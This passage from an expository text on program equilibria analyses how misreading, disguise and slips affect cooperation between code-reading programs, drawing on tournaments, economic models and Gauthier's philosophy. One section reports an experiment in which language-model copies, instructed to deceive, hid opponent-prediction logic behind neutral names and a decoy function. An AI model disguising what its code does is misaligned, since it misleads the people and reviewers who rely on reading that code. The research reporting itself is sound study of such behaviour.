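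Disguise is different because Ben controls it. Anna could measure how often a faulty connection garbles code and rely on that figure. She can't do this with disguises, because Ben improves them as he learns how her program reads code. Disguise can also lower *a* indirectly, if Anna narrows her acceptance set to keep disguised programs out and so rejects honest partners.

### Slips, and errors inside a simulation

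A slip is a mistake in carrying out an action. For example, Anna's program reads Ben's correctly and decides to cooperate, but it defects instead. If slips happen 5% of the time in both directions, a program that would otherwise have a = 1 and f = 0 has a = 0.95 and f = 0.05. Misreadings could produce the same numbers. But slips are equally likely whatever program Ben submits, so he can't look for one that makes them more likely, as he can with misreadings.

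A slip also differs from the extra defection of the partner in the previous section who defects 5% more. That defection is part of the partner's code, so an accurate reader can take it into account. A slip happens after the program has finished, so reading the code doesn't reveal it.

When programs simulate each other, the effect of misreading depends on whether the simulated programs can misread too. Anna's ε-grounded FairBot reads Ben's code once in the real game. The simulated copy of Ben's program then reads Anna's code, and so on. If Anna's computer gives the simulated programs the exact text, only the first reading can fail. But if the unreliable reader is part of each program, every reading in the chain can fail, and each program copies the mistakes of the runs below it. With ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of seeing DefectBot instead of the true program, two ε-grounded FairBots each cooperate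 95% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

### The right program with the wrong random numbers

Simulation can mislead even when the simulated code is correct. As before, we can treat a program's randomness as an extra input, in this case a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose Ben's program defects if the first number on its list is below 0.1. Anna's program simulates Ben's with the correct code, but it has to supply its own list because it doesn't have access to Ben's. The simulation and the real program each defect 10% of the time, but independently. In 9% of games Ben's program defects after cooperating in the simulation, and in another 9% it cooperates after defecting there.

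Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer examined how much this matters in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Their programs use the random numbers to decide when to stop simulating. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. The first number below ε is the third, so the program runs every player's program on the list without its first number, and again on the list without its first two. A program whose list starts with 0.02 plays its opening move without simulating any program. Each simulated program has fewer numbers before the first one below ε than the program that started it, so the process always ends, even with many players. The programs store and reuse each result, because otherwise they could repeat the same simulations a huge number of times.

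If all players' programs receive the same list, they all work from the same imaginary history. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a version of Tennenholtz's folk theorem for this case, which also covers average payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating. The programs may have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a thief who randomly picks one of 20 resources to steal, when the others can stop him only by catching him at the right one.

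Filan worried that the players would have to agree on a source of random numbers and on how to use it. Oesterheld accepted that this was a drawback compared with the original ε-grounded programs. The programs still halt if the players choose slightly different values of ε, but if the players use unrelated lists of random numbers, their randomness is private again.

With private lists, nobody simulates a player's program on his real list, and he can exploit this. His program can make defection depend on a number just after the point where the simulations stop. Every simulation that Anna's program runs uses the same number in that position, so checking more steps doesn't improve her chance of catching him. If he defects with probability q, each opponent detects it with probability at most q. Those detections are independent of each other and of what he really does.

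The main example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in a fixed order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A single lawyer can't prevent this, but two lawyers can enforce a split that gives every pirate 9.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability q, and each of the others detects it independently with probability q. They can punish him by hiring lawyers or by defecting themselves. Pirate 1's average payoff is then:

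| Probability that pirate 1 defects | If the others respond with lawyers | If the others respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 75% | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Hiring lawyers deters a pirate who always defects. But if he defects 10% of the time, both of the other pirates detect it in only 1% of games, and one lawyer is useless. Responding with defection deters occasional defection, because pirate 1 gets nothing when he cooperates and another pirate defects, but it doesn't deter a pirate who always defects. If pirate 1 defects 75% of the time, he gets more than 10 under either punishment, and mixing the two doesn't help. So the pirates can't sustain full cooperation with private randomness. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that this holds for simulation-based programs in general, under a mild condition on halting. With shared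 randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because both punishers see the same defection and can hire lawyers together.

Private randomness is less of a problem when payoffs are additive, as they are in the running game. In another three-player game from the paper, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 2 defects with probability q, he gains 5q. Each of the others detects this with probability at least q(1 − ε), and then player 3 withholds his 3 and player 1 takes 3 from player 2. Player 2 loses at least 6q(1 − ε), which exceeds his gain if ε < 1/6. Players 1 and 3 don't need to coordinate, because each punishment lowers his payoff by 3 whether or not the other occurs.

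Rare defection can be profitable in two-player games too. In one such game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 2's program keeps everything 10% of the time. If player 1's program runs it once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 averages $2.16, more than the $2 he would get by always returning $4. If player 1's program runs it twice with separate random numbers and requires both simulations to return $4, player 2 averages only $1.94. The extra run is feasible because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anyone.

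### Misreading in a tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong, in which every program received its opponent's source code. In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Mennen (2013) reported that the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted randomly. A defector with the right words in its code did take part, but it did not win, contrary to Oesterheld's recollection.

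An entry named SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot searched its opponent's code for the words "quine" (a program that reproduces its own text), "eval" (a command that runs code) and "thread". A participant who checked the results found that the bot cooperated with an entry by the user selbram, which defected against everyone, because that entry's code contained "quine". The bot would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, because DefectBot's code contains none of the three words. It therefore had f = 1 against both a complicated defector and the simplest one. It came last with 20 points, while selbram tied for fourth with 34.

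The word disguised Selbram's program by accident. He explained in the discussion that he had written the program to copy its opponent's behaviour, with an extra check on whether the opponent could reproduce itself properly, and had expected much more mutual cooperation. But anyone who had known about the test could have included the word on purpose to pass it. In a later tournament that Filan took part in, many programs cooperated if they found a particular string that meant "I will cooperate with you".

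Programs that ran their opponents made other mistakes. One participant pointed out that a random program can cooperate in a simulation and then defect in the real game, and thought that this, combined with luck, had put the random programs on top. Luck played a part, since each pair met only once and three identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. When another participant reran the tournament 100 times, the winner dropped to third on average, and the other two random programs to sixth and seventh.

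The user nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated code that used `eval`, because it had replaced that command with a faulty version. It had the other program's correct text but ran it in the wrong environment. The user Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a program that simulated it twice would run out of time. This amounts to deliberately causing a blank reading. Quinn's program had the highest average in the reruns.

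### Language models as readers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how accurately language models predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The models saw the code in its original form, with the class names replaced, and with nearly all names replaced by meaningless strings. The last version tests harmless garbling, because the program still does the same thing. Six of the models had these accuracies:

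| Model | Original names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models did almost as well without the names, but the two smallest in the table lost 10 to 13 percentage points. Reasoning before answering also mattered. In the table, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 always reason first, and the other models were told to think step by step. Without that instruction, Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code fell from 80% to 40%. These models are now well behind the best available, so their error rates may overstate how often current models misread such code.

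Overall accuracy doesn't determine a and f. If half the programs were cooperative, an accuracy of 88% could mean a = 1 and f = 0.24, or a = 0.76 and f = 0. The test is also easier than reading an opponent in a program game, because it counts both CooperateBot and tit for tat as cooperative, although only tit for tat would punish a defector.

The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that act randomly. Part of this drop in accuracy is unavoidable. A program that has a 5% chance of defecting in each round has about a 60% chance of not defecting in ten rounds, so even a perfect reader can't be sure of the answer.

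In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds of submissions. Before writing, each copy saw the program its opponent had submitted in the previous round, so it was preparing for a program that the opponent might already have replaced, a case of substitution. The programs themselves received the opponent's current code and could have corrected for this, but they used that code much less after the first round.

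Some copies had instructions to deceive their opponents where this would help. One of them planned a program for a game about collecting coins on a grid. The program would predict the opponent's next move but hide this behind a function called `naive_greedy_move` and a comment about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program kept the prediction under neutral names but left out the decoy function and the comment. Overall, the deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not measure how often a disguise fooled its reader, so the experiment shows that models attempt disguise but gives no value for f.

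They also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The instructions suggested, among other things, counting how often "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear in the opponent's code, much like the word searches of 2013. In ten matches between separately written programs, 85.5% of moves were cooperative. All of these programs were trying to cooperate, so the figure gives a rough estimate of *a*. The matches don't measure *f*, because none of them included a defector with the right words in its code.

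## Why does cooperating with many programs not protect against misreading one?

A program that cooperates with many different programs is not necessarily robust to misreading them. Cooperating with many programs helps only if the reader still cooperates when it sees a corrupted copy of a cooperative program, and if the same errors do not make defecting programs look cooperative too often.

The formulas for a and f separate the two kinds of robustness. Both add up the perception probabilities R over the acceptance set. A theorem about diversity tolerance establishes which programs are in that set, and so which terms are in the sums. For example, Oesterheld concluded in 2022 that the programs he studied are robust both to details of syntax and to the choice between simulation and proof. But the size of each term depends on the connection, the reader and Ben's attempts at disguise, none of which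 the theorem limits.

Suppose that each player's program receives last year's version of the other's program 70% of the time, and that last year both players submitted CooperateBot. If both now submit ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05, they always cooperate, because the old and new programs both cooperate. If Ben submits DefectBot instead, Anna's program still receives CooperateBot 70% of the time, so it cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.715. Ben would then average 3 × 0.715 + 1 = 3.145, more than the 3 he gets by cooperating.

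If both players submit CliqueBots, each program recognises the other only 30% of the time, and both players average 1.60. Neither player gains by switching, because CliqueBot would never cooperate with the new program and the player who switched would get at most 1. The CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium, but they rarely cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBots do cooperate but are not in equilibrium, so neither pair has misreading tolerance. When every reading is correct, both pairs always cooperate and are in equilibrium.

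### A proof about the wrong program

A Löbian FairBot requires a proof before it cooperates, but this may not protect it from misreading, because the proof can be about the wrong program, the wrong input, or both. With perfect reading, Anna's program proves that p₂(p₁) is "cooperate", and p₂(p₁) is what Ben's program does in the game. With misreading, Anna's program receives p̂₂ and proves that p̂₂(p₁) is "cooperate", while Ben's program receives p̂₁ and plays p₂(p̂₁).

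If Ben submits DefectBot and it arrives as CooperateBot, Anna's program finds a valid proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates with DefectBot and Anna gets 0.

An error by Ben's program can do the same harm. Suppose both players submit Löbian FairBots and Anna's program reads Ben's correctly. It correctly proves that Ben's program cooperates when it reads hers correctly, so it cooperates. But Ben's program misreads hers as DefectBot, finds no proof of cooperation and defects. Anna gets 0 although her program made no mistake and Ben did not try to cheat her.

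Misreading removes the protection from exploitation that Barasz and colleagues built into programs like Löbian FairBot. If two Löbian FairBots each have an independent 1% chance of misreading the other as DefectBot, both cooperate in 98.01% of games and both defect in 0.01%. In the other 1.98%, one cooperates while the other defects.

Simulation has the same limit. Running p̂₂ more often, or searching through longer proofs, gives Anna's program more information about what p̂₂ does, but not about whether Ben submitted it. Duclaux and colleagues point out the same gap for a version of DupocBot that has only partial information, since the actual opponent may not be among the programs its proofs cover.

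### Punishing one's own kind

The two problems arise separately in an economic model that predates most of this literature. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) studies a population of players who meet in random pairs. Each player follows a fixed rule and receives a signal about the opponent's rule before acting. Players usually switch to the best-performing rule in use, sometimes copy another player at random, and very rarely try a rule that nobody is using.

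If players can always tell whether an opponent has the same rule, the population ends up with a rule much like CliqueBot, which cooperates with players that have the same rule and punishes everyone else. This rule may have several versions that differ only in irrelevant details and do not recognise each other, so players with different versions punish each other while the population moves from one version to another. This is the extra-space problem, and a test that ignored these details would solve it.

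When signals are unreliable, players still typically all end up with the same rule, so there is no diversity to tolerate. A player could then be sure that his opponent uses the same rule, whatever the signal, yet the successful rule still punishes opponents who appear different. Levine and Pesendorfer explain that players respond to signals as if half of the population used another rule. A rule that stopped punishing would cooperate more often with copies of itself, but it would also give more to any rival that entered the population.

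Filan also separated the two ideas when he and Oesterheld discussed what one might want from a program. He mentioned working well with a broad range of programs and, as something slightly different, failing "not so badly" when cooperation fails. He did not know of a good formal definition of the second.

### The equilibrium condition

How often can a program accept defectors before cooperation stops being an equilibrium? Suppose Anna and Ben submit cooperative programs that accept each other with probability a. Ben gets 3 when Anna's program cooperates and 1 when his own defects, so he averages

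3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a.

If he submits DefectBot instead, Anna's program cooperates with probability f and he averages 1 + 3f. He has no reason to switch if 1 + 2a ≥ 1 + 3f, or

2a ≥ 3f.

The false-acceptance rate f can therefore be at most two-thirds of the correct-acceptance rate a. For an ε-grounded FairBot that reads perfectly, a = 1 and f = ε against DefectBot, so the condition becomes ε ≤ 2/3, which is also the limit in the standard theory.

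Ben might also choose a program that cooperates some of the time. If it cooperates with probability q, he averages 3f + (1 − q), and the condition is

2a ≥ 3f − q.

Here f is the probability that Anna's program accepts this particular program. If a = 0.9, DefectBot is profitable once f exceeds 0.60. A program that cooperates half the time gives up half of the gain from defecting, so it is profitable only once f exceeds about 0.77. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if the condition holds for every program that Ben could submit.

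The programs may also differ in how well they read. Let a and f be the probabilities that Anna's program cooperates with Ben's cooperative program and with DefectBot, and let b be the probability that Ben's cooperative program cooperates with hers. Ben averages 3a + 1 − b if he submits the cooperative program and 1 + 3f if he submits DefectBot, so he has no reason to switch to DefectBot if 3(a − f) ≥ b. His incentive to cooperate therefore depends mainly on how well Anna's program distinguishes a cooperative partner from a defector, and improving how well his own program reads does not strengthen it.

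These formulas assume the two readings are independent. Errors that tend to occur together would give the same averages in the running game, but not in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. With a = 0.9, two cooperative programs average 2.89 if their errors are independent and 2.80 if they always err together.

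If Ben can disguise a defecting program perfectly, Anna's program accepts it as often as it accepts a real cooperator. Then f = a, and the condition becomes 2a ≥ 3a, which holds only if a = 0. Similarly, cooperation in Levine and Pesendorfer's population disappeared in the long run when they added a rule that could pass for any other.

### The same condition in economics and philosophy

Block and Levine (2015) analysed almost the same case in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*. Each player commits to a "code of conduct", which specifies how to respond to a signal. The signal indicates, with some error, whether the other player has chosen the same code. The code they examine cooperates if the signal is "same" and defects if it is "different", so it is a CliqueBot that sometimes misreads the other program.

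Let m be the probability of a false alarm, meaning that the signal is "different" when the codes are the same. Let d be the probability that the signal correctly exposes a different code. In their game, the other player's cooperation is worth 5 and one's own defection is worth 1. A player who follows the code averages 5 − 4m, and one who always defects averages 6 − 5d. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

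d ≥ 1/5 + 4m/5.

Since a = 1 − m and f = 1 − d, this is the same as 4a ≥ 5f. The numbers differ from those in 2a ≥ 3f only because cooperation is worth 5 instead of 3. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the signal has to detect a defector at least 20.8% of the time. The condition does not depend on how many different codes a player would accept if he could see them clearly.

The standard theory of program games is the special case with no errors. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, assume that deviating from the code always produces a warning signal and following it never does, so a = 1 and f = 0. They show how computer programs fit this case and include a short Windows command-line program that compares its own file with the opponent's.

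A model can also include only one kind of error. Block and Levine note that earlier work by Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman covers deceivers whose opponents sometimes see through them, but not honest players whose opponents mistake them for liars. In such a model, f can vary but a is always 1.

Part of this condition also appears in philosophy. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who cooperates with others of the same disposition. This requires people to recognise each other's dispositions at least some of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes humans as at least "translucent" because we can often predict what others will do, though nobody thinks our intentions are completely visible.

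Gauthier had argued that a constrained maximizer does better than an ordinary one because he has some chance of cooperating, while the ordinary maximizer has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) objects that this chance has to be large enough to outweigh the losses from occasional exploitation. If being exploited is worth 0, the probability of detecting a defector times the payoff from cooperation has to exceed the payoff from defection. With payoffs of 3 and 1, this means detecting defectors more than a third of the time. The condition 2a ≥ 3f gives the same threshold when a = 1. The article adds that players need common knowledge of how well each can detect dispositions.

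In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) revised Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation and examined which values the measures of translucency can take. He still found the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. He thought it may apply only to a single rational person who enters a population of simple rule-followers.

### Why a wider acceptance set can make things worse

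Accepting more programs can make a program more likely to cooperate with a partner it misreads, but it can also make it more likely to cooperate with a deviator. Adding a perceived program p̂ to the acceptance set raises a, the rate of accepting the cooperative partner c, by R(p̂ | c) and f, the rate of accepting the deviator d, by R(p̂ | d). Neither rate can fall, and both rise if c and d can each be perceived as p̂.

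For example, suppose Anna's program perceives Ben's program as follows:

| What Anna's program perceives | If Ben's program is cooperative | If Ben's program is a disguised defector |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of itself | 90% | 0% |
| A reworded copy | 7% | 2% |
| Some other cooperative program | 1% | 68% |
| A defecting program | 2% | 30% |

The disguise rarely looks like Anna's own program, but it often looks like a cooperative program of some other kind. Anna can choose how many of these readings to accept:

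| Accepted readings | a | f | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from the disguised defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| Exact and reworded copies | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.94 | 1.06 |
| All programs that seem cooperative | 0.98 | 0.70 | 2.96 | 3.10 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Accepting reworded copies helps a lot and has little downside. Accepting every program that seems cooperative adds only one percentage point to a but raises f to 0.70, and the disguised defector now earns more than a cooperator. When all readings are correct, this third option allows cooperation with a wider range of programs than the first two.

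Accepting another reading makes the equilibrium condition easier to satisfy only if a cooperator produces that reading more than 1.5 times as often as the deviator, or 2R(p̂ | c) > 3R(p̂ | d). Levine and Pesendorfer's model sets a stricter standard, because a rule also has to earn more than a rival when each makes up half of the population. With the running game's payoffs, the rule that wins in the long run cooperates only on readings that are more than twice as likely to come from its own kind. In the example, reworded copies pass both tests, and other cooperative programs fail both.

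Tests more careful than a word search can also accept defectors, even when every reading is correct. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes several attempts to recognise programs that never exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. One attempt runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. It quickly accepts an ε-grounded FairBot, but it also accepts a program designed to beat it. That program runs its opponent on an empty input and copies the result. CooperateBot ignores the input and cooperates, so the program passes the test. But the tester crashes on the empty input, and the program defects when its opponent crashes, so the program has f = 1.

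In another attempt, the tester edits a copy of its opponent's code, replacing every simulation of the tester with "cooperate", and checks whether the edited program can still defect. An exploiter can pass this test by defecting only if the tester defects against DefectBot, because the edit replaces that simulation with "cooperate" too. The exploiter fails if the edit replaces only simulations of how the tester treats that opponent.

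But the tester rejects its own copies, because they contain no such simulation. A rule that also covered programs that modify their opponent before examining it would fix this, but it would also accept another exploiter, which rewrites its opponent's code so that the opponent always defects and then inspects the result.

### A 1% chance of seeing a defector

To compare the programs from the earlier sections, suppose each has a 1% chance of perceiving the other player's program as DefectBot, whatever it actually is, and otherwise reads it correctly. The percentages below are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured from real programs.

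A CliqueBot cooperates with its copy 99% of the time, so both players average 2.98. The pair stays in equilibrium if no other program can pass as a copy (f = 0), and would do so even if a defector could pass up to 66% of the time.

A Löbian FairBot also cooperates with its copy 99% of the time. It accepts many programs that CliqueBot rejects, but this doesn't help when it misreads its copy as DefectBot, because it defects against DefectBot too.

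For ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05, the figure is 99.05% if only the outermost reading can fail. The program cooperates in the 99% of games where it reads correctly, and in 5% of the rest. The extra 0.05 percentage points come from the program's random cooperation, which would also benefit a real DefectBot, and not from recognising different kinds of cooperative program. The pair is also very slightly out of equilibrium, because Ben could gain 0.0005 by always defecting when his program perceives DefectBot, instead of 95% of the time.

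If the simulated programs can misread too, with independent errors at every level, the ε-grounded FairBots cooperate only ε/(1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 0.01)) = 0.05/0.0595, or 84% of the time. Mistakes spread up the chain of simulations, much as two tit-for-tat players echo a mistaken defection. Each player averages 2.68. The pair is no longer in equilibrium, because Ben does better by submitting CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. CooperateBot doesn't misread anything during the simulation, so Anna's program cooperates 99.05% of the time and Ben averages 2.97. That outcome isn't stable either, since Anna could then submit DefectBot and get 4.

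### When the errors are harmless

Tolerating different programs does help against some errors. Suppose 10% of readings contain a fault. Nine in ten of these faults are harmless, such as an extra space or a renamed variable, and the rest make the program look like DefectBot. CliqueBot rejects every faulty copy, so it cooperates only 90% of the time and its author's average payoff is 2.80. An ε-grounded FairBot runs the program it reads, and a harmless fault doesn't change the result. If only the outermost reading can fail, it still cooperates about 99% of the time, and its author's average payoff is 2.98.

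This is an advantage of simulation in general. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes simulation-based programs as relatively robust because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave the same. A Löbian FairBot has the same advantage if its proof search is long enough to handle the garbled text.

If a fraction g of readings are faulty and a fraction h of those faults are harmful, CliqueBot cooperates with its copy with probability 1 − g, while an ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − gh(1 − ε). Diversity tolerance therefore protects only against errors that turn a cooperative program into another member of the acceptance set. When every fault is harmful, FairBot has almost no advantage over CliqueBot.

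Some faults are only partly harmful. Suppose a fault makes Ben's ε-grounded FairBot look like a version that defects outright 5% of the time. Anna's program then cooperates about 67% of the time and a Löbian FairBot never cooperates, just as if Ben had submitted that version.

Harmless changes can also mislead a reader that predicts behaviour, as replacing the names in programs did for most of the language models Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested. The result for the ε-grounded FairBot assumes that it runs the garbled code without error.

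Even harmless errors create a problem for equilibrium. When Anna's program simulates Ben's, it supplies its own exact text as input. In the real game, Ben's program receives a faulty version of that text 10% of the time, so a fault distinguishes the real game from a simulation. Ben can exploit this with a program that cooperates if it receives the exact text of Anna's program and otherwise defects.

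Every simulation of this program cooperates, so Anna's program cooperates 99.05% of the time, as often as with an honest copy. But Ben's program defects in 10% of real games, so he averages 3 × 0.9905 + 0.10 = 3.07, compared with 2.98 if he submits an honest copy. In the equilibrium condition, f = 0.9905 and q = 0.90, so 3f − q = 2.07, which exceeds 2a = 1.98. The same trick works against a Löbian FairBot because it proves only how Ben's program responds to the exact text.

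| | CliqueBot | Löbian FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation if 1% of readings show DefectBot | 99% | 99% | 99.05% |
| Most that a player can gain by switching | Nothing | Nothing | 0.0005 |
| Cooperation if another 9% of readings have harmless faults | 90% | 99% | 99.05% |
| Most that a player can gain by switching | Nothing | 0.09 | 0.09 |

CliqueBot avoids the trick because it never accepts Ben's program. The diversity-tolerant programs cooperate more often when harmless faults occur, but they are no longer in equilibrium unless they also check how Ben's program responds to faulty copies of their own text.

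## How much misreading can cooperation survive?

Cooperation can survive a lot of misreading if every failed reading is blank. In the running game, two players can always cooperate in equilibrium even if each learns nothing about the other in two out of three games. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) proved this in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* for players who may learn each other's strategy by talking. Cooperation is harder to sustain in models that also allow false readings.

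### When a failed reading is blank

In the game, each player first chooses a strategy, which he cannot change afterwards. The players then talk, and each learns the other's whole strategy with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. Finally, each player's strategy determines his action based on what he has learned. A strategy corresponds to a program, and p is the probability that one program successfully reads the other.

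Bachi and colleagues base their results on a strategy called nice_q, where q is a number between 0 and 1:

```
if the reading is blank:
    cooperate with probability q
if the opponent's strategy is nice_q:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

This is a CliqueBot with a rule for blank readings. The version nice_0 defects on a blank, and nice_1 cooperates.

Suppose Anna and Ben both choose nice_q. Anna's strategy cooperates if it recognises Ben's, and with probability q if the reading is blank, so a = p + (1 − p)q. If Ben switches to DefectBot, Anna's strategy cooperates only on some of the blanks, so f = (1 − p)q. The equilibrium condition 2a ≥ 3f then becomes

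q ≤ 2p/(1 − p).

At p = 1/3 the right-hand side is 1, so the players can use nice_1 and always cooperate. If Ben defected, he would get 4 in the two-thirds of games where Anna's reading is blank and 1 in the rest. His average would be 3, the same as he gets by cooperating.

When p is below 1/3, the largest q that the condition allows gives a = p + 2p = 3p. If the two readings succeed or fail independently, both players cooperate with probability (3p)². For example, at p = 0.2, q is 0.5, a is 0.6 and f is 0.4, so 2a and 3f are both 1.2. With independent readings, both players then cooperate in 36% of games.

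| Readings that succeed (p) | Largest q in equilibrium | Each player cooperates | Both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 15% | 2% | 1.30 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 30% | 9% | 1.60 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 60% | 36% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 90% | 81% | 2.80 |
| 33.3% or more | 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |

How a program responds to blanks makes a large difference. Two players who use nice_0 are in equilibrium at any p, but at p = 0.2 they both cooperate in only 4% of games.

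Bachi and colleagues proved that when readings are independent, no other strategy does better if both players use it. Suppose a strategy sometimes defects after recognising its own copy. It could instead always cooperate with recognised copies and cooperate less often on blanks, keeping a the same. This change lowers f, because a defector benefits from cooperation on blanks but not from cooperation between copies. A strategy should therefore always cooperate with a copy it recognises, then add as much cooperation on blanks as the equilibrium condition allows.

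For other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold for full cooperation is what a player gains by defecting unnoticed, divided by how much less he gets if the other player notices. In the running game, this is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium grows gradually with p in the table, but with other payoffs it can jump from none to full. Suppose each player gets 1.3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Then cooperation is impossible in equilibrium when p is below 0.25, and full cooperation is possible when p is 0.25 or higher. Compared with mutual defection, a player loses 1 by cooperating alone and gains only 0.3 from mutual cooperation, so cooperating some of the time loses him more than it gains.

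### Better readings and correlated readings

Bachi and colleagues proved that better reading, meaning a higher p, never removes a pair of equilibrium payoffs in this model. Suppose p rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A strategy can respond to a third of the copies it recognises as if it had read a blank, so it acts on recognising a copy 20% of the time, as before. It can still use every successful reading to catch deviators, so deviating becomes no more attractive. If the readings are correlated, the proof also requires a source of random numbers that both players can see.

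The players' readings are plausibly correlated, because a conversation that reveals Ben to Anna may well reveal Anna to Ben. With p = 0.2 and nice_½, the probability that both players cooperate rises from 36% to 40% if their readings always succeed or fail together, though each still cooperates 60% of the time. The average payoff in the running game depends only on how often each player cooperates, so it stays the same, as does the equilibrium condition. In other versions of the game, correlation raises the average payoff if a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, and lowers it if he gains more.

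Bachi and colleagues point to a television game show whose contestants talked for several minutes and then each chose whether to share the prize money or try to take it all. Contestants cooperated 42% of the time. Both cooperated in 21% of games, compared with the 17.6% expected if their choices were independent. Their choices would be independent if both used the same nice_q and their readings were independent, so the readings may have been correlated, or contestants may have used a variety of strategies.

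The players need not be equally good readers, though Bachi and colleagues assume for simplicity that they are. If Ben's strategy reads Anna's with probability p, Anna loses at most 3p by switching to DefectBot, and she gains 1 for each time she would have cooperated. In equilibrium, she can therefore cooperate with probability at most 3p. If Ben reads her only 10% of the time, she can cooperate at most 30% of the time, however well she reads him.

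### A strategy that recognises only itself

The strategy nice_q tolerates blank readings but not differences between programs. If Anna chooses nice_½ and Ben chooses nice_⅓, each program defects when it recognises the other, although it would cooperate with a copy of itself. At p = 0.2, Anna averages 1.40 and Ben 1.93, while two copies of nice_½ would earn 2.20 each. Better reading lowers both players' payoffs, because their programs cooperate only when they fail to recognise each other. At p = 1, both always defect and get 1 each.

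Neither diversity tolerance nor misreading tolerance implies the other. A pair of ε-grounded FairBots can have diversity tolerance without misreading tolerance. Two copies of nice_½ have misreading tolerance, at least for blank readings, without diversity tolerance.

Bachi and colleagues consider the narrowness of nice_q an advantage. Because nice_q treats every strategy other than itself as a defector, every deviation has the same f, and the most profitable one is to defect every time. If two copies of nice_q are in equilibrium, they therefore remain so whatever strategies are added. A strategy that accepted a wider range of partners would have to be rechecked after each addition, because a new strategy might exploit it.

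In this setting, a strategy is a rule for responding to the other player's strategies. By Cantor's theorem, there are always more such rules than there are strategies to respond to, so no list of strategies can contain every possible response to the strategies on it. nice_q is safe against any strategy added to the list, but as a result it also rejects the harmless ones.

### Gauthier's translucent cooperators

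In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier had asked a similar question about translucent people, whose dispositions others can read only imperfectly. He compared constrained maximizers with straightforward maximizers, who always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

His condition uses two probabilities and the make-up of the population. Let s be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. If they fail, both defect. Let e be the probability that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one, which happens when the constrained maximizer mistakes the other's disposition and cooperates. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. With the running game's payoffs, the averages are

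constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rs − (1 − r)e
straightforward maximizer: 1 + 3re.

The constrained maximizer does better if

2s > 3e + e(1 − r)/r.

Suppose half of the population are constrained maximizers, who cooperate with each other in two-thirds of their meetings and are exploited in one-fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximizers. Their average payoff is 1.57, and the straightforward maximizers' is 1.30. If only 10% are constrained maximizers, the averages are 0.95 and 1.06, so the constrained maximizers do worse. The two types do equally well when about 21% of the population are constrained maximizers.

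When nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, r is close to 1 and the condition reduces to 2s > 3e, which has the same form as 2a ≥ 3f. The term that drops out accounts for losses to straightforward maximizers. If e is above zero, this term grows without limit as r approaches zero, so a few translucent constrained maximizers cannot establish themselves among straightforward maximizers.

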